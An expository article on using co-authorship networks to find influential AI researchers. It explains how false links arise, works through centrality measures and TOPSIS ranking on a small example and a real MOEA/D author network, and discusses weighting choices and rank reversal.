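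A co-authorship link can still help show who drives a field when one author contributed resources rather than ideas. Ponomariov and Boardman cite an argument by Biagioli and Galison that authorship rewards several kinds of capital, including grants, graduate students and contacts. Someone who supplies those to 20 projects may well shape the field without contributing an idea to any of them, so their position in the network isn't proof of scientific leadership.

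Small technical contributions can also make someone a co-author. Newman mentions that biomedical researchers commonly become co-authors in return for synthesising a chemical that the experiment needs. The person who made the chemical may have little else to do with the team.

Purchased authorship is worse, because the two linked authors may have no real connection. Paper mills are businesses that produce papers, often fabricated ones, and sell places on the author list. If H and I had each bought a place on P5, the nine-author network would look the same as it does now, with a link between them as strong as the one between D and E. Fractional weighting doesn't prevent this, because it reduces the weight of links from papers with long author lists, and a fraudulent paper can have a short one.

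Repeated collaboration is a better clue to whether people really worked together. Real teams often publish together again, while strangers who bought places on the same paper have no particular reason to. A cluster of people who appear together on only one paper therefore deserves a closer look. This pattern doesn't prove that they bought their places, because students who wrote one paper together and then left research would look the same.

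Other contributors are thanked but not listed as authors. Sellergren and colleagues write that feedback and insight from Ellery Wulczyn and Greg Corrado "significantly enhanced" their report, but neither is on its author list. *Gemini 2.5* thanks Joel Zhang, an independent developer who built the set-up through which Gemini played a Pokémon game, which an appendix describes in detail. Zhang gets no co-authorship links from the report, while a Google employee in operations may get 3,294.

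### Does co-authorship measure collaboration?

Most studies use co-authorship to measure collaboration. This assumes that co-authors have worked together, that people who work together end up publishing together, and that more shared papers mean a closer working relationship.

The usual common-sense defence of the assumption about signing is that two people named on the same paper must have had something to do with each other. Ponomariov and Boardman cite the sociologist Grit Laudel (2002) for the view that this is plausible. Honorary and purchased authors are exceptions, and so are most pairs on a list of 3,295 names. Ponomariov and Boardman think such exceptions are relatively easy to handle statistically, and for most university research they may be right. But in AI, one company report can create more links than decades of computer science papers, so an analyst has to deal with false links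 first.

Ponomariov and Boardman worry much more about collaborations that never lead to a joint paper. They used a national survey that asked researchers at American universities about their closest collaborators, including those they had never published with. Only slightly more than half of these collaborations had led to co-authorship. The share may well be lower for looser collaborations. We also can't use the survey to estimate how many co-authors had never collaborated, because it covered only pairs who had worked together.

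The disagreement is partly about what counts as collaboration. Laudel argued that people can collaborate without sharing a research goal, each following their own interests. By that definition, lending equipment or explaining a method counts, so co-authorship is unlikely to capture most collaboration. The maps can still be defended as showing joint research that reached print, which is narrower but worth knowing. This defence holds only if the analyst interprets the scores in that narrower sense.

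Ponomariov and Boardman found that whether a collaboration led to co-authorship depended more on the relationship between the two people than on what either contributed intellectually. Joint papers may therefore be a biased sample of collaborations. A random sample would also leave the map with too few links, but it would not systematically favour anybody. With a biased sample, people who are good at maintaining relationships may have more links than equally useful colleagues.

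The same finding also supports Newman's original argument that most co-authors know one another. If authorship follows personal relationships, a co-authorship network may map acquaintance quite well but intellectual contribution less well.

Katz and Martin (1997) made the sociological objection that later studies cite most often. In *What is Research Collaboration?*, they called co-authorship "no more than a partial indicator of collaboration". They also showed that institutions or countries can appear to collaborate without any two individuals doing so. For example, Newman wrote his own paper alone but gave two addresses, the Santa Fe Institute and Cornell University, so a map of institutions could link the two.

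Researchers who build these maps often accept this point but proceed anyway. In *Women, artificial intelligence, and key positions in collaboration networks*, Hajibabaei, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2022) linked 115,717 AI researchers through 40,806 publications from 2000 to 2019. They call co-authorship a meaningful proxy for collaboration, citing Katz and Martin for the caveat that it captures only one main aspect of collaboration. They then call the 5% of researchers with the most co-authors "social researchers" and say these researchers may influence the network by passing on or receiving information. The caveat should have made that interpretation more tentative, since a paper with a long author list can give someone hundreds of co-authors they have never spoken to.

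When teams are small, more shared papers probably mean a closer relationship, and Lu and Pope are a convincing case. But two engineers who are both named on five successive company reports may share only an employer.

### Author order and contribution statements

The order of names can show who did most of the work, if the field has a convention and the authors followed it. In many sciences, the first author does the largest share and the last author leads the group. Hajibabaei and colleagues used this idea to score each author's contribution. They count the first and last authors as the major contributors, followed by the second and next-to-last, and give each author a score of 1/p, where p is the author's position in the list.

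These statements aren't quite consistent. If p is the position counted from the front, P1's four authors get 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so D, the last author, gets the least. If p is the position counted from the nearer end, they get 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, so D gets as much as A. The choice could easily change who appears to lead a laboratory.

Both versions fail when the order doesn't reflect contribution. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes an audio model, lists its contributors alphabetically within groups, so Bin Lin would get full credit because of alphabetical order. In the Gemini report the order is random, according to a note at the end of the list, but Slashdot relayed the discovery that the initials of the first 43 names spelled out a hidden message, so somebody must have arranged at least those.

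Contribution statements are more useful in such cases. The StepAudio report lists 34 core contributors, 62 contributors and five sponsors, which makes 101 people and 5,050 links. Keeping only the 561 links between core contributors would probably give a more accurate network of the people who built the model. Removing only the sponsors would leave 4,560 links.

The groups can also help distinguish authors with similar names. The StepAudio report lists Xiangyu Tony Zhang as a core contributor, Xianwei Zhang as a contributor, and Xiangyu Zhang as a sponsor. A database that stores surnames and first initials would record all three as "Zhang, X.", but the report's groups show that they are different people.

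Contributor labels vary from one report to another. Sellergren and colleagues list technical leads, core contributors, contributors, sponsors and a separate group of leads, and they also mark two co-first authors and a last author. *Gemini 2.5* doesn't sort its list into such groups. Even where two companies use the same label, a core contributor at one may not have done as much as a core contributor at the other.

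Even a perfect statement of this kind would describe what each person did, whereas a link represents a relationship between two people. Two core contributors to an audio model may have worked together on its training, or one may have prepared the data while the other built the servers. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would need records of who worked with whom, or would have to ask the contributors, as Ponomariov and Boardman's survey did.

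## Four ways to measure a central position

The sociologist Linton Freeman clarified the basic measures of position in the 1970s. Since the late 1940s, psychologists had run experiments on small groups whose members could pass messages only along certain channels. The first experiments linked a central position to being seen as the leader, but later results were often contradictory, and researchers kept inventing new measures. Freeman (1979), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, complained that with many of them it was "difficult or impossible to discover what, if anything, they are measuring".

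Freeman started with a star, a network in which one person has a link to everyone else and the others have no links among themselves. Nobody disputed that the person in the middle is central. That person has the most links, is nearest to everybody, and lies between every other pair. These three properties belong to the same person in a star, but not in most other networks. They give the first three measures below: degree, closeness and betweenness. Eigenvector centrality has a separate origin.

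### Degree

Degree is the number of distinct co-authors a node has:

degree of i = Σ a(i,j), summed over all other authors j,

where a(i,j) is 1 if i and j have a link and 0 if not. In the nine-author network, D has 4, A, B, C and E have 3, F and G have 2, and H and I have 1. These add up to 22, twice the number of links, because every link has two ends. Dividing by n − 1, the most co-authors anyone could have, gives D a relative degree of 4/8, or 0.5.

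Freeman treated degree as an index of communication activity. Degree counts only direct contacts and weights them all equally. D's link to E is the only connection between two groups, but it adds as much to D's degree as D's link to C does.

Weighted degree adds up the weights of a researcher's links instead of counting the links. With Newman's fractional weights, the sum equals the researcher's number of co-authored papers, so a study that reports both this sum and a paper count measures nearly the same thing twice.

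### Closeness

Closeness is high when an author is few steps from the others:

closeness of i = (n − 1) / Σ d(i,j),

where d(i,j) is the distance between i and j in links. The score is 1 divided by the author's average distance. D is one step from A, B, C and E and two steps from F and G, which makes eight steps to six people, so D gets 6/8 = 0.75. E gets 6/9 = 0.67, A, B and C get 6/11 = 0.55, and F and G get 6/13 = 0.46.

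Freeman interpreted closeness in two ways. An author with short distances to the others depends on few intermediaries, and news that starts with that author should reach everybody soonest. Both interpretations require news to take the shortest route and every step to take equally long.

H and I are missing from these sums because no path leads to them from D. Freeman noted that the measure is "only meaningful for a connected graph", and he had to leave closeness blank for the 13 of the 34 possible five-node networks that were not connected. Co-authorship networks are almost never connected, so an analyst has to handle the unreachable pairs somehow. An obvious choice is to calculate closeness separately inside each component. For H and I, n is then 2 and the only distance is 1, so both get 1/1 = 1. Two people who wrote one paper together and have no other co-authors now rank above D, and on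 a real map hundreds of such pairs could share first place.

One solution is to score only the largest component, which drops H and I from the ranking. Harmonic centrality keeps them. It takes 1 divided by each distance before adding, and counts an unreachable author as 0:

harmonic centrality of i = [Σ 1/d(i,j)] / (n − 1),

with n now the number of authors in the whole network. D has four co-authors at distance 1 and two people at distance 2, which gives (4 + 1)/8 = 0.625. E gets (3 + 1.5)/8 = 0.5625, and H gets 1/8 = 0.125. H and I are now last, below F and G at 0.4375, as one would expect for two people cut off from everybody else.

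### Betweenness

Betweenness counts how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes:

betweenness of i = Σ g(s,t,i) / g(s,t), summed over all pairs s and t other than i,

where g(s,t) is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and g(s,t,i) is the number of those that pass through i. Freeman published the measure in 1977, and credits J. M. Anthonisse with developing it independently in 1971.

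D lies on every path from A, B or C to E, F or G, so D scores 3 × 3 = 9, one point for each pair. E lies on every path from A, B, C or D to F or G, so E scores 4 × 2 = 8. Everyone else scores 0. As a check, the distances between the 22 connected pairs add up to 39, and a path of d links has d − 1 people in the middle, so the scores must add up to 39 − 22 = 17, which matches 9 + 8.

The fraction in the formula matters when two shortest paths tie. Suppose D and G also write a paper together. The shortest paths from A, B, C and D to F can now go through either E or G, so E and G each get half a point for each of those four pairs. The new paper lowers E's betweenness from 8 to 2, even though E had no part in it. E's degree and closeness don't change.

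Freeman saw betweenness as potential control, since a person who sits between others can withhold or distort what passes between them. The measure assumes that messages follow the shortest path, with one picked at random when several are equally short.

Listing every shortest path would take far too long on a large network. Newman and the computer scientist Ulrik Brandes each published a faster method in 2001. It handles one starting author at a time:

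- Starting from A, the program finds B, C and D at distance 1, E at distance 2, and F and G at distance 3.
- It then works back from the far end. F and G each pass one path to E, which gives E 2 points. E passes on those two paths and the one that ends at E itself, which gives D 3 points.
- After repeating this from every author, the program adds up the points and halves them, because it has counted each pair from both ends.

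D scores 18 and E scores 16, which halve to 9 and 8. The running time grows with the number of links times the number of authors, according to *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks*, a later paper by Newman. For Franceschet's map of computer science, that product is about 1.6 trillion. A modern computer can do this calculation, but analysts of very large networks often estimate the scores by running the procedure from a random sample of authors.

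### Eigenvector centrality and PageRank

Degree counts every co-author equally. Eigenvector centrality gives more credit for co-authors who themselves score high:

λ × x(i) = Σ x(j), summed over i's co-authors j,

where x(i) is the score of author i and λ is a constant, the largest for which the equations have a solution. Shvydun (2025), in *Zoo of Centralities*, credits the measure to the sociologist Phillip Bonacich.

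Repeated calculation finds the scores, even though the definition looks circular. Everyone starts with a score of 1, and in each round a person's new score is the sum of their co-authors' previous scores. After one round the scores equal the degrees, so A and E tie at 3. In the second round A gets 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 from B, C and D, while E gets only 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 from D, F and G. Further rounds widen the gap until the proportions settle. With D set to 1, A, B and C have 0.89, E has 0.46, and F and G have 0.22. The constant λ is about 3.12. D's co-authors' scores sum to 3 × 0.89 + 0.46 = 3.13, which matches λ apart from rounding.

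Authors H and I end with 0. Their raw scores stay at 1 in every round while the others roughly triple, so their share shrinks toward 0. This happens to every component except the one with the largest λ, often the one with the longest author list. If the 20 newcomers from the clustering example join the network with their one joint paper, their group has a λ of 19. They tie for first place, and all nine original authors drop to 0. A single technical report with thousands of names could have the same effect on a map of AI research.

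PageRank, which Google's founders designed to rank web pages, changes two things. Each node divides its score equally among its neighbours instead of giving the full amount to each, and every node gets a small basic score:

PageRank of i = (1 − α)/n + α × Σ PageRank(j)/degree(j), summed over i's co-authors j.

PageRank is the share of time a random walker would spend on each author. At each step, the walker follows a random link from the current author with probability α, and otherwise jumps to a random author in the network. With α at its usual value of 0.85, D scores 0.145, E 0.124, H and I 0.111 each, A, B and C 0.110 each, and F and G 0.090 each.

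The division makes PageRank much less sensitive to long author lists. When the 20 newcomers are added, each gets exactly the average score, and D still leads with 1.3 times the average. But PageRank also has a problem with small components. H passes most of its score to I and gets the same amount back, which puts both slightly above A.

In a co-authorship network, PageRank is usually roughly proportional to degree, so high scores on both measures are not independent evidence. Co-authorship links have no direction, and without the random jumps, PageRank within a component is exactly proportional to degree. PageRank is often described as a measure of the quality of someone's connections, which makes sense on the web, where links have a direction.

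### The bridge and the member of a dense group

These are all the scores for the nine-author network:

| Measure | A, B, C | D | E | F, G | H, I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Closeness within component | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Harmonic centrality | 0.52 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.44 | 0.125 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Eigenvector centrality (D = 1) | 0.89 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0 |
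| PageRank | 0.110 | 0.145 | 0.124 | 0.090 | 0.111 |

D ranks first on every measure except closeness within components, so the choice of measure hardly matters for D. It matters a great deal for A and E, who each have two papers and three co-authors. E is the stronger bridge, with a betweenness of 8 against A's 0, but A has almost twice E's eigenvector score because A belongs to a dense group in which A's co-authors are all linked to one another and to D.

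An analyst looking for someone who could introduce one group to another would choose E, while one looking for the core of the largest group would choose A. Neither result shows which of them drives the field. A's eigenvector score also depends heavily on P1 having four authors, since that one paper created all three of A's links.

### What each measure assumes about the traffic

Freeman advised choosing a measure to suit the question, and *Centrality and network flow* (Borgatti, 2005) made this advice more precise. Borgatti argued that every centrality measure implicitly assumes something moves through the network in a particular way, and classified these movements by their route and by how they spread. Some things take only shortest paths, while others wander and may pass the same person twice. A parcel leaves one person when it reaches the next, gossip stays with the teller and passes to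 one listener at a time, and a broadcast reaches all the neighbours at once.

Borgatti then simulated different kinds of traffic and compared the results with the standard formulas. Each formula was fully reliable only for the kind of traffic it assumed, and the most common measures did not suit most of the kinds researchers usually study. For example, betweenness fits a parcel that takes the shortest route, and eigenvector centrality fits influence that spreads to all neighbours at once and can return to people it has already reached.

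Unlike someone handing over a parcel, D still knows a research method after explaining it to E, and E's co-authors can also learn it from a published paper or a conference talk. E therefore has much less control over what F and G learn than a betweenness of 8 suggests. Betweenness may work better for things that do pass from person to person, such as an introduction, an unpublished result or a warning that a method doesn't work. *Network Centrality Metrics Based on Unrestricted Paths, Walks and Cycles* (2025) cites Freeman and David Krackhardt for a similar argument, that people with high betweenness have social power because they can control communication.

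Even for such things, counting only shortest paths can give odd results. Suppose a tenth author, J, writes one paper with D and another with E. This creates a second route between the two groups, but the direct link D–E is shorter, so J's betweenness is 0. Newman's paper on random walks uses a similar example and proposes letting messages move at random, so that people like J get some credit. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) reviews that measure along with flow betweenness, which measures how much of the maximum flow between two nodes would pass through a third. Both are more realistic for gossip, but they still leave out readers who learn of an idea from a journal.

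### Why hundreds of centralities exist

Importance depends on what moves through the network and how, so researchers can always propose another measure. Shvydun catalogues over 400 and says that more than 40 new ones appear each year. Most surveys cover only 50 to 70. One measure in the catalogue, "TOPSIS centrality", merges several scores into one.

Many of the 400 measures are less original than their names suggest. Shvydun found identical measures under different names, as well as different measures that share a name. For example, Nils Petter Gleditsch used the idea behind harmonic centrality in 1968 to study airline routes, and later researchers reinvented it as "distance-weighted reach", "valued centrality" and "nodal efficiency".

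*Centrality Measures in Networks* (2016) shows that the standard centrality measures all use one of a few kinds of information about a node, such as the number of walks that start there or the number of shortest paths that cross it, and process that information in much the same way. An analyst who adds a fifth or sixth standard measure may therefore learn very little.

How much the measures overlap depends on the network. *Consistency and differences between centrality measures across distinct classes of networks* (2019) compared 17 measures on 212 real networks and found that they were generally positively correlated, but much more strongly in some networks than in others. The variation was mainly due to how far a network divides into communities. Co-authorship maps vary a lot in this respect, so measures that agree on one map may not agree on another.

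### What missing papers and merged names do to the scores

Errors in the corpus and the author records affect some measures far more than others. In the nine-author network, suppose first that the database lacks P3, the paper by D and E. Then suppose instead that P3 is present but the database has merged A and F into one "Wang Wei". The table gives the scores of D and E, in that order:

| Measure | Correct network | P3 missing | A and F merged |
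|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 4, 3 | 3, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Closeness within component | 0.75, 0.67 | 1, 1 | 0.83, 0.71 |
| Harmonic centrality | 0.625, 0.5625 | 0.375, 0.25 | 0.64, 0.57 |
| Betweenness | 9, 8 | 0, 0 | 1, 0.5 |
| Eigenvector centrality (D = 1) | 1, 0.46 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.75 |

Degree is the most stable, because a missing paper changes only the degrees of the people who wrote it. Betweenness breaks down in both cases. Without P3 every author scores 0, and after the merge Wang Wei becomes the main bridge with a score of 3.5. Closeness is more misleading. Without P3 the network splits into three groups, and everyone in each group is linked to everyone else in it, so all nine authors get a perfect 1.

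A missing bridge is the worst case, and most errors on a large map do less damage. Leaving out P2, for instance, would change nothing in the table. In *Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data*, Shvydun tested 16 measures on 113 real networks and found that some were highly vulnerable to missing information. Other experiments suggest that missing data affects centrality scores less when people have more links on average, probably because a second route can often replace a lost one. Long author lists add many links, so they may make a map's scores look stable without making them more meaningful.

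In Newman's rankings, "Wang, X." may be several people whose records the database combined. The name was among the ten with the highest betweenness in condensed matter physics, but not among the ten with the most papers or the ten with the most co-authors. Combined records could produce that pattern, but so could a single well-placed physicist.

Analysts can test their own maps for this kind of fragility by deleting a further 10% of the links at random, recalculating the scores, and checking whether the same people still rank highest. *Estimating the sensitivity of centrality measures w.r.t. measurement errors* (2017) examined two ways to estimate how much errors distort the scores, using the observed network and an assumed error rate. One worked well in many cases, while the other, which tried to fill in the missing data, gave useful estimates only for purely random networks. However, analysts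 have to guess the kind and amount of error, and deleting links at random poorly imitates a database that lacks a whole conference.

### A real AI community ranked four ways

*A Survey of Decomposition-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (Huang and Li, 2024) maps the researchers who work on MOEA/D, a family of algorithms for problems with several conflicting goals, such as designing a part that is both light and strong. The algorithms break a problem into many simpler ones and solve them together by keeping and varying the best candidates, loosely as evolution does. Huang and Li collected the papers in Web of Science that cited the 2007 article by Qingfu Zhang and Hui Li that introduced the method. After exclusions, they had 5,404 papers by 10,532 authors.

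The network is in many pieces. Its main component has more than 5,700 authors, a little over half the total, and the rest belong to roughly 1,000 isolated groups, mostly of fewer than five people who apply the method to some practical problem. Closeness calculated inside components would have put many of these people at the top. Huang and Li avoided that by using PageRank for the main ranking, with degree, weighted degree and betweenness beside it. This is their top ten:

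| PageRank order | Degree | Weighted degree | Betweenness | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Qingfu Zhang | 227 | 111.5 | 0.059 | 150 |
| 2. Yaochu Jin | 111 | 70.4 | 0.021 | 94 |
| 3. Kalyanmoy Deb | 108 | 53.0 | 0.013 | 78 |
| 4. Hisao Ishibuchi | 102 | 106.4 | 0.013 | 150 |
| 5. Shengxiang Yang | 118 | 59.2 | 0.017 | 78 |
| 6. Maoguo Gong | 112 | 57.6 | 0.012 | 74 |
| 7. Kay Chen Tan | 139 | 54.5 | 0.028 | 72 |
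| 8. Carlos A. Coello Coello | 118 | 53.9 | 0.034 | 83 |
| 9. Licheng Jiao | 122 | 50.5 | 0.034 | 64 |
| 10. Jun Zhang | 138 | 44.8 | 0.026 | 57 |

Betweenness here is a share of the highest possible value, which makes networks of different sizes comparable. For weighted degree, a paper with n authors adds 1/n to the link between each pair of them. A four-author paper therefore adds 0.75 to each author's total (1/4 for each of three co-authors), so the column is close to a paper count, with a small discount for papers with few authors.

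Huang and Li list 50 authors, chosen by PageRank. Among these, the ten with the highest PageRank are also the ten with the most co-authors. Eight of them are in the top ten for weighted degree and seven in the top ten for betweenness. The overlap with betweenness may be smaller in the full network, since the list would leave out anyone who connects separate groups but has a low PageRank. In Newman's data for astrophysics and for condensed matter physics, only four of the ten authors with the most co-authors were also in the top ten for betweenness.

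The measures agree much better on who belongs in the top ten than on the order. Tan and Jun Zhang have the most co-authors after Qingfu Zhang but come seventh and tenth on PageRank. Jin, Deb and Ishibuchi come second, third and fourth with the fewest co-authors of the ten. It is safe to conclude that all ten are well connected, but Deb's four-place lead over Tan doesn't mean much.

Further down the list, an author's rank can depend heavily on the measure. Yusuke Nojima is 25th on PageRank and has only 35 co-authors. He makes the top ten for weighted degree, largely because his prolific partnership with Ishibuchi is the strongest tie in the network. But his betweenness is the lowest of the 50, because hardly any shortest paths between other people run through him.

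Xin Yao, Rui Wang and Ling Wang rank in the top ten only on betweenness. They may well be important bridges, but many researchers share the names Rui Wang and Ling Wang, so those two entries need checking by hand.

Qingfu Zhang ranks first on all four measures, and no reasonable choice of formula would change that. The choice of corpus favors him, though, because every paper in it cites his article. Huang and Li introduce the ranking as a way to find the "most influential authors". Their later remark that it indicates only social connections, and should not be used to measure research impact or reputation, is a safer guide to what the four columns measure.

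## Combining the measures into one ranking with TOPSIS

Four centrality measures can give four different top-ten lists, but someone choosing a keynote speaker or a laboratory to fund usually wants one. Maghsoudi and colleagues found it hard to identify influential authors from so many metrics, so they combined them with TOPSIS, the Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution. In *A new method of identifying influential nodes in complex networks*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2014) gave another reason to combine measures: each has its own disadvantages.

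That reason is only partly convincing. Averaging several thermometers works because their errors are mostly unrelated, but centrality measures are all calculated from the same co-authorship links, so a missing paper or two people merged under one name can distort several of them at once.

Ching-Lai Hwang and Kwangsun Yoon introduced TOPSIS in 1981 for choosing among options, such as fighter aircraft, that score differently on several criteria. On a network, the options are authors and the criteria are centrality measures. Du and colleagues presented their paper as the first to use TOPSIS this way, but *A hybrid algorithm based on Community Detection and Multi-Attribute Decision-Making* (Jalayer, Azheian and Kermani, 2018) credits a 2013 conference talk in Bielefeld. Mesgari, Kermani and colleagues published that work in 2015 in *Identifying Key Nodes in Social Networks Using Multi-Criteria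 Decision-Making Tools*. TOPSIS reached Maghsoudi and colleagues' map of AI research through Mehrdad Kermani, who also co-wrote that study.

### The seven steps

1. Build the decision matrix, a table with a row for each author and a column for each measure. Call author i's score on measure j x(i,j).
2. Put the columns on a common scale by dividing each score by the square root of the sum of squares in its column: r(i,j) = x(i,j) / √[Σ x(k,j)²], summed over all authors k. This is vector normalisation.
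3. Multiply each column by its weight: v(i,j) = w(j) × r(i,j). The weights add up to 1.
4. Find the best point, which has the highest v in each column, and the worst point, which has the lowest. (For a criterion such as price, where less is better, swap them.)
5. Measure each author's distance from both points: S⁺(i) = √Σ[v(i,j) − best(j)]² and S⁻(i) = √Σ[v(i,j) − worst(j)]², summed over all measures j.
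6. Calculate the score C(i) = S⁻(i) / [S⁺(i) + S⁻(i)], which runs from 0 to 1. Its usual name is relative closeness, but it has nothing to do with closeness centrality.
7. Rank the authors from the highest score to the lowest.

Authors A to G, the larger component of the nine-author network, make a convenient example. H and I have a perfect closeness of 1 inside their own component, so including them would make two people with one paper the standard for closeness. The decision matrix is:

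| Author | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness | Eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (each) | 3 | 0.545 | 0 | 0.889 |
| D | 4 | 0.750 | 9 | 1 |
| E | 3 | 0.667 | 8 | 0.458 |
| F, G (each) | 2 | 0.462 | 0 | 0.216 |
| Root of the sum of squares | 7.746 | 1.525 | 12.042 | 1.917 |

D's degree of 4 becomes 4/7.746 = 0.5164 after normalisation, and an equal weight of 0.25 brings it to 0.1291. Doing the same for every entry gives the weighted matrix, with the distances and scores beside it:

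| Author | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness | Eigenvector | To best | To worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.0968 | 0.0894 | 0 | 0.1160 | 0.1931 | 0.0946 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.1291 | 0.1230 | 0.1869 | 0.1304 | 0 | 0.2276 | 1.00 |
| E | 0.0968 | 0.1093 | 0.1661 | 0.0597 | 0.0816 | 0.1754 | 0.68 |
| F, G | 0.0645 | 0.0757 | 0 | 0.0281 | 0.2276 | 0 | 0 |

D has the highest value in every column, and F and G have the lowest, so the best and worst points match real authors. On a larger map, they usually don't match anyone. E's score is 0.1754/(0.0816 + 0.1754) = 0.68. The score gives E's position between the best and worst points, which depend on who else is on the list, so it doesn't mean that E has 68% of D's influence.

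### Choosing the weights

Even with equal weights, betweenness affects these scores far more than the other measures do. It accounts for 67% of the squared distance between the best and worst points, compared with 20% for eigenvector centrality, 8% for degree and 4% for closeness. Betweenness varies most because five of the seven authors have zero betweenness. Many authors on a real map also have zero, so betweenness probably dominates there too. The missing paper and the merged name in the earlier examples also distorted betweenness more than any other measure.

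A different normalisation reduces the imbalance. If the analyst rescales every column to run from 0 to 1, E's score falls to 0.59 and A's rises to 0.44. *TOPSIS-RAD* (Costa, Lima and colleagues, 2026) presents software that does this even when running what the paper calls traditional TOPSIS. Two studies that both report "TOPSIS with equal weights" may therefore have used different normalisations.

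An analyst who cares mainly about who belongs to the core of the largest group might set the weights at 0.4 each for degree and eigenvector centrality and 0.1 each for closeness and betweenness. A is then 0.0947 from the best point and 0.1498 from the worst, so it scores 0.1498/0.2445 = 0.61. E is 0.1248 from the best point and 0.0991 from the worst, so it scores 0.0991/0.2239 = 0.44. A, B and C replace E in second place, even though the papers and links are the same.

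The change is large partly because step 5 squares the weighted differences, so a weight four times as large counts 16 times as much in the squared distance. If degree and eigenvector centrality have equal weights, and so do the other two measures, E loses second place once the first pair makes up just over 70% of the total weight.

The weights set how much bridging makes up for a weaker place in the core. The right choice depends on what the list is for, so it can't be determined from the network. Published league tables have the same problem. *Managing Critical Rank Reversals in TOPSIS* (Shih, Shyur and Hu, 2026) cites a study by Kaliszewski of 50 Polish universities, in which the top-ranked university changed with the weights.

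### Weights from a formula or from experts

Some researchers calculate the weights from the data. *A modified weighted TOPSIS to identify influential nodes in complex networks* (Hu, Du and colleagues, 2016) called the equal weights in the original method "not reasonable" and proposed an algorithm to replace them. Two widely used formulas for calculating weights are entropy weighting and CRITIC (Criteria Importance Through Intercriteria Correlation).

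*Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks based on entropy weight method* combines centralities using entropy weighting, which starts with each author's share p of a column's total. The column's entropy is −Σ p ln p / ln n, where n is the number of authors. It equals 1 when all authors have the same share. The column's weight is proportional to 1 minus the entropy, so measures on which authors differ more get more weight. CRITIC multiplies each column's standard deviation by the sum of 1 − r over the other columns, where r is the correlation between that column and each other one. A measure gets more weight if it varies a lot and doesn't repeat the others.

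| Weights | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness | Eigenvector | E's score | A, B and C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Set by hand | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| CRITIC | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

With entropy weights, the combined ranking is almost a ranking by betweenness alone. The formula gives betweenness a high weight because most authors score zero on it, but that is no reason to think it more relevant to who drives a field. Calculated weights have the advantage of preventing an analyst from adjusting the list to suit a favourite, but they still rest on the judgement that a measure matters more when authors differ more on it.

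The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) instead derives the weights from expert judgment. Experts compare the criteria two at a time, stating, for example, how much more betweenness matters than degree. Jalayer and colleagues describe an early use by Fox and Everton, who combined AHP with TOPSIS to find the key people in the terrorist network around Noordin Top and discussed how changes in the weights affected the ranks. Costa and colleagues mention a shorter procedure, the Best-Worst Method, in which experts compare each criterion only with the most and least important ones.

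Expert weights are probably the best of these options for a funder with a definite purpose, because they make the judgement open to challenge. But the experts need to understand the measures they are weighting. Someone who takes betweenness to mean "influence" will give it a high weight for the wrong reason.

### Overlapping measures

TOPSIS treats each criterion as separate evidence, but centrality measures overlap. Among authors A to G, the correlation is 0.90 between degree and closeness and 0.92 between closeness and betweenness. An author with many co-authors is likely to score well on several measures for the same reason, so TOPSIS may count one advantage two or three times.

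Adding more measures can make this worse. Jalayer and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and colleagues that ranked members of a research and development team on eight criteria. Four were the centralities used here and four measured gaps between a person's contacts, so all eight came from the structure of the same network. Adding PageRank is also risky because it is roughly proportional to degree on a co-authorship map, so including both gives degree nearly twice its stated weight.

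CRITIC reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. A simpler check is to leave out one measure at a time. Without betweenness, and with equal weights on the other three, A scores 0.66 and E scores 0.42. E's second place in the original ranking therefore depends entirely on betweenness, which the score of 0.68 doesn't show.

### When a strength should not offset a weakness

TOPSIS lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, E comes second despite an eigenvector score less than half of D's, because E is a strong bridge. This may suit a general list of prominent people, but not a funder who needs somebody to connect two groups. A, for example, has a betweenness of 0, and no number of well-connected co-authors would make A a bridge.

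One remedy is to set a minimum for each criterion. Costa and colleagues' version of TOPSIS removes any option that falls below a minimum before ranking the rest, and caps very high scores at a level the user considers good enough. A cap could be useful for maps of AI research, where one report with thousands of authors can give someone more co-authors than a whole career of ordinary papers would.

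VIKOR, a related method, penalises a serious weakness without excluding anybody. It considers both an author's total shortfall from the best scores and their largest single shortfall. If both count equally and the four measures have equal weights, D scores 0 (the best); E scores 0.54; A, B and C score 0.79; and F and G score 1. A scores closer to F than to D partly because A's largest shortfall, on betweenness, is as large as F's.

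### Rank reversal

Adding or removing one option can change the order of the others, even if their scores on the criteria stay the same. This is called rank reversal. Shih and colleagues illustrate it with a simplified version of Hwang and Yoon's aircraft problem. They use equal weights and divide each column by its highest value, a form of linear normalisation.

| Aircraft | Speed | Range | Payload | TOPSIS score | Score with aircraft 5 |
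|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1,500 | 20,000 | 0.203 | 0.158 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2,700 | 18,000 | 0.786 | 0.529 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2,000 | 21,000 | 0.380 | 0.246 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1,800 | 20,000 | 0.378 | 0.260 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4,050 | 21,000 | – | 0.765 |

Aircraft 3 initially ranks just ahead of aircraft 4. Adding aircraft 5, whose range is 1.5 times the previous best, reverses their order. Aircraft 5 raises the maximum range, which lowers the other aircraft's normalised ranges and shrinks aircraft 3's advantage over aircraft 4 on that criterion. Shih and colleagues found that the order stayed the same when aircraft 5 only matched the previous best range, and reversed once it exceeded that range by more than about 20%.

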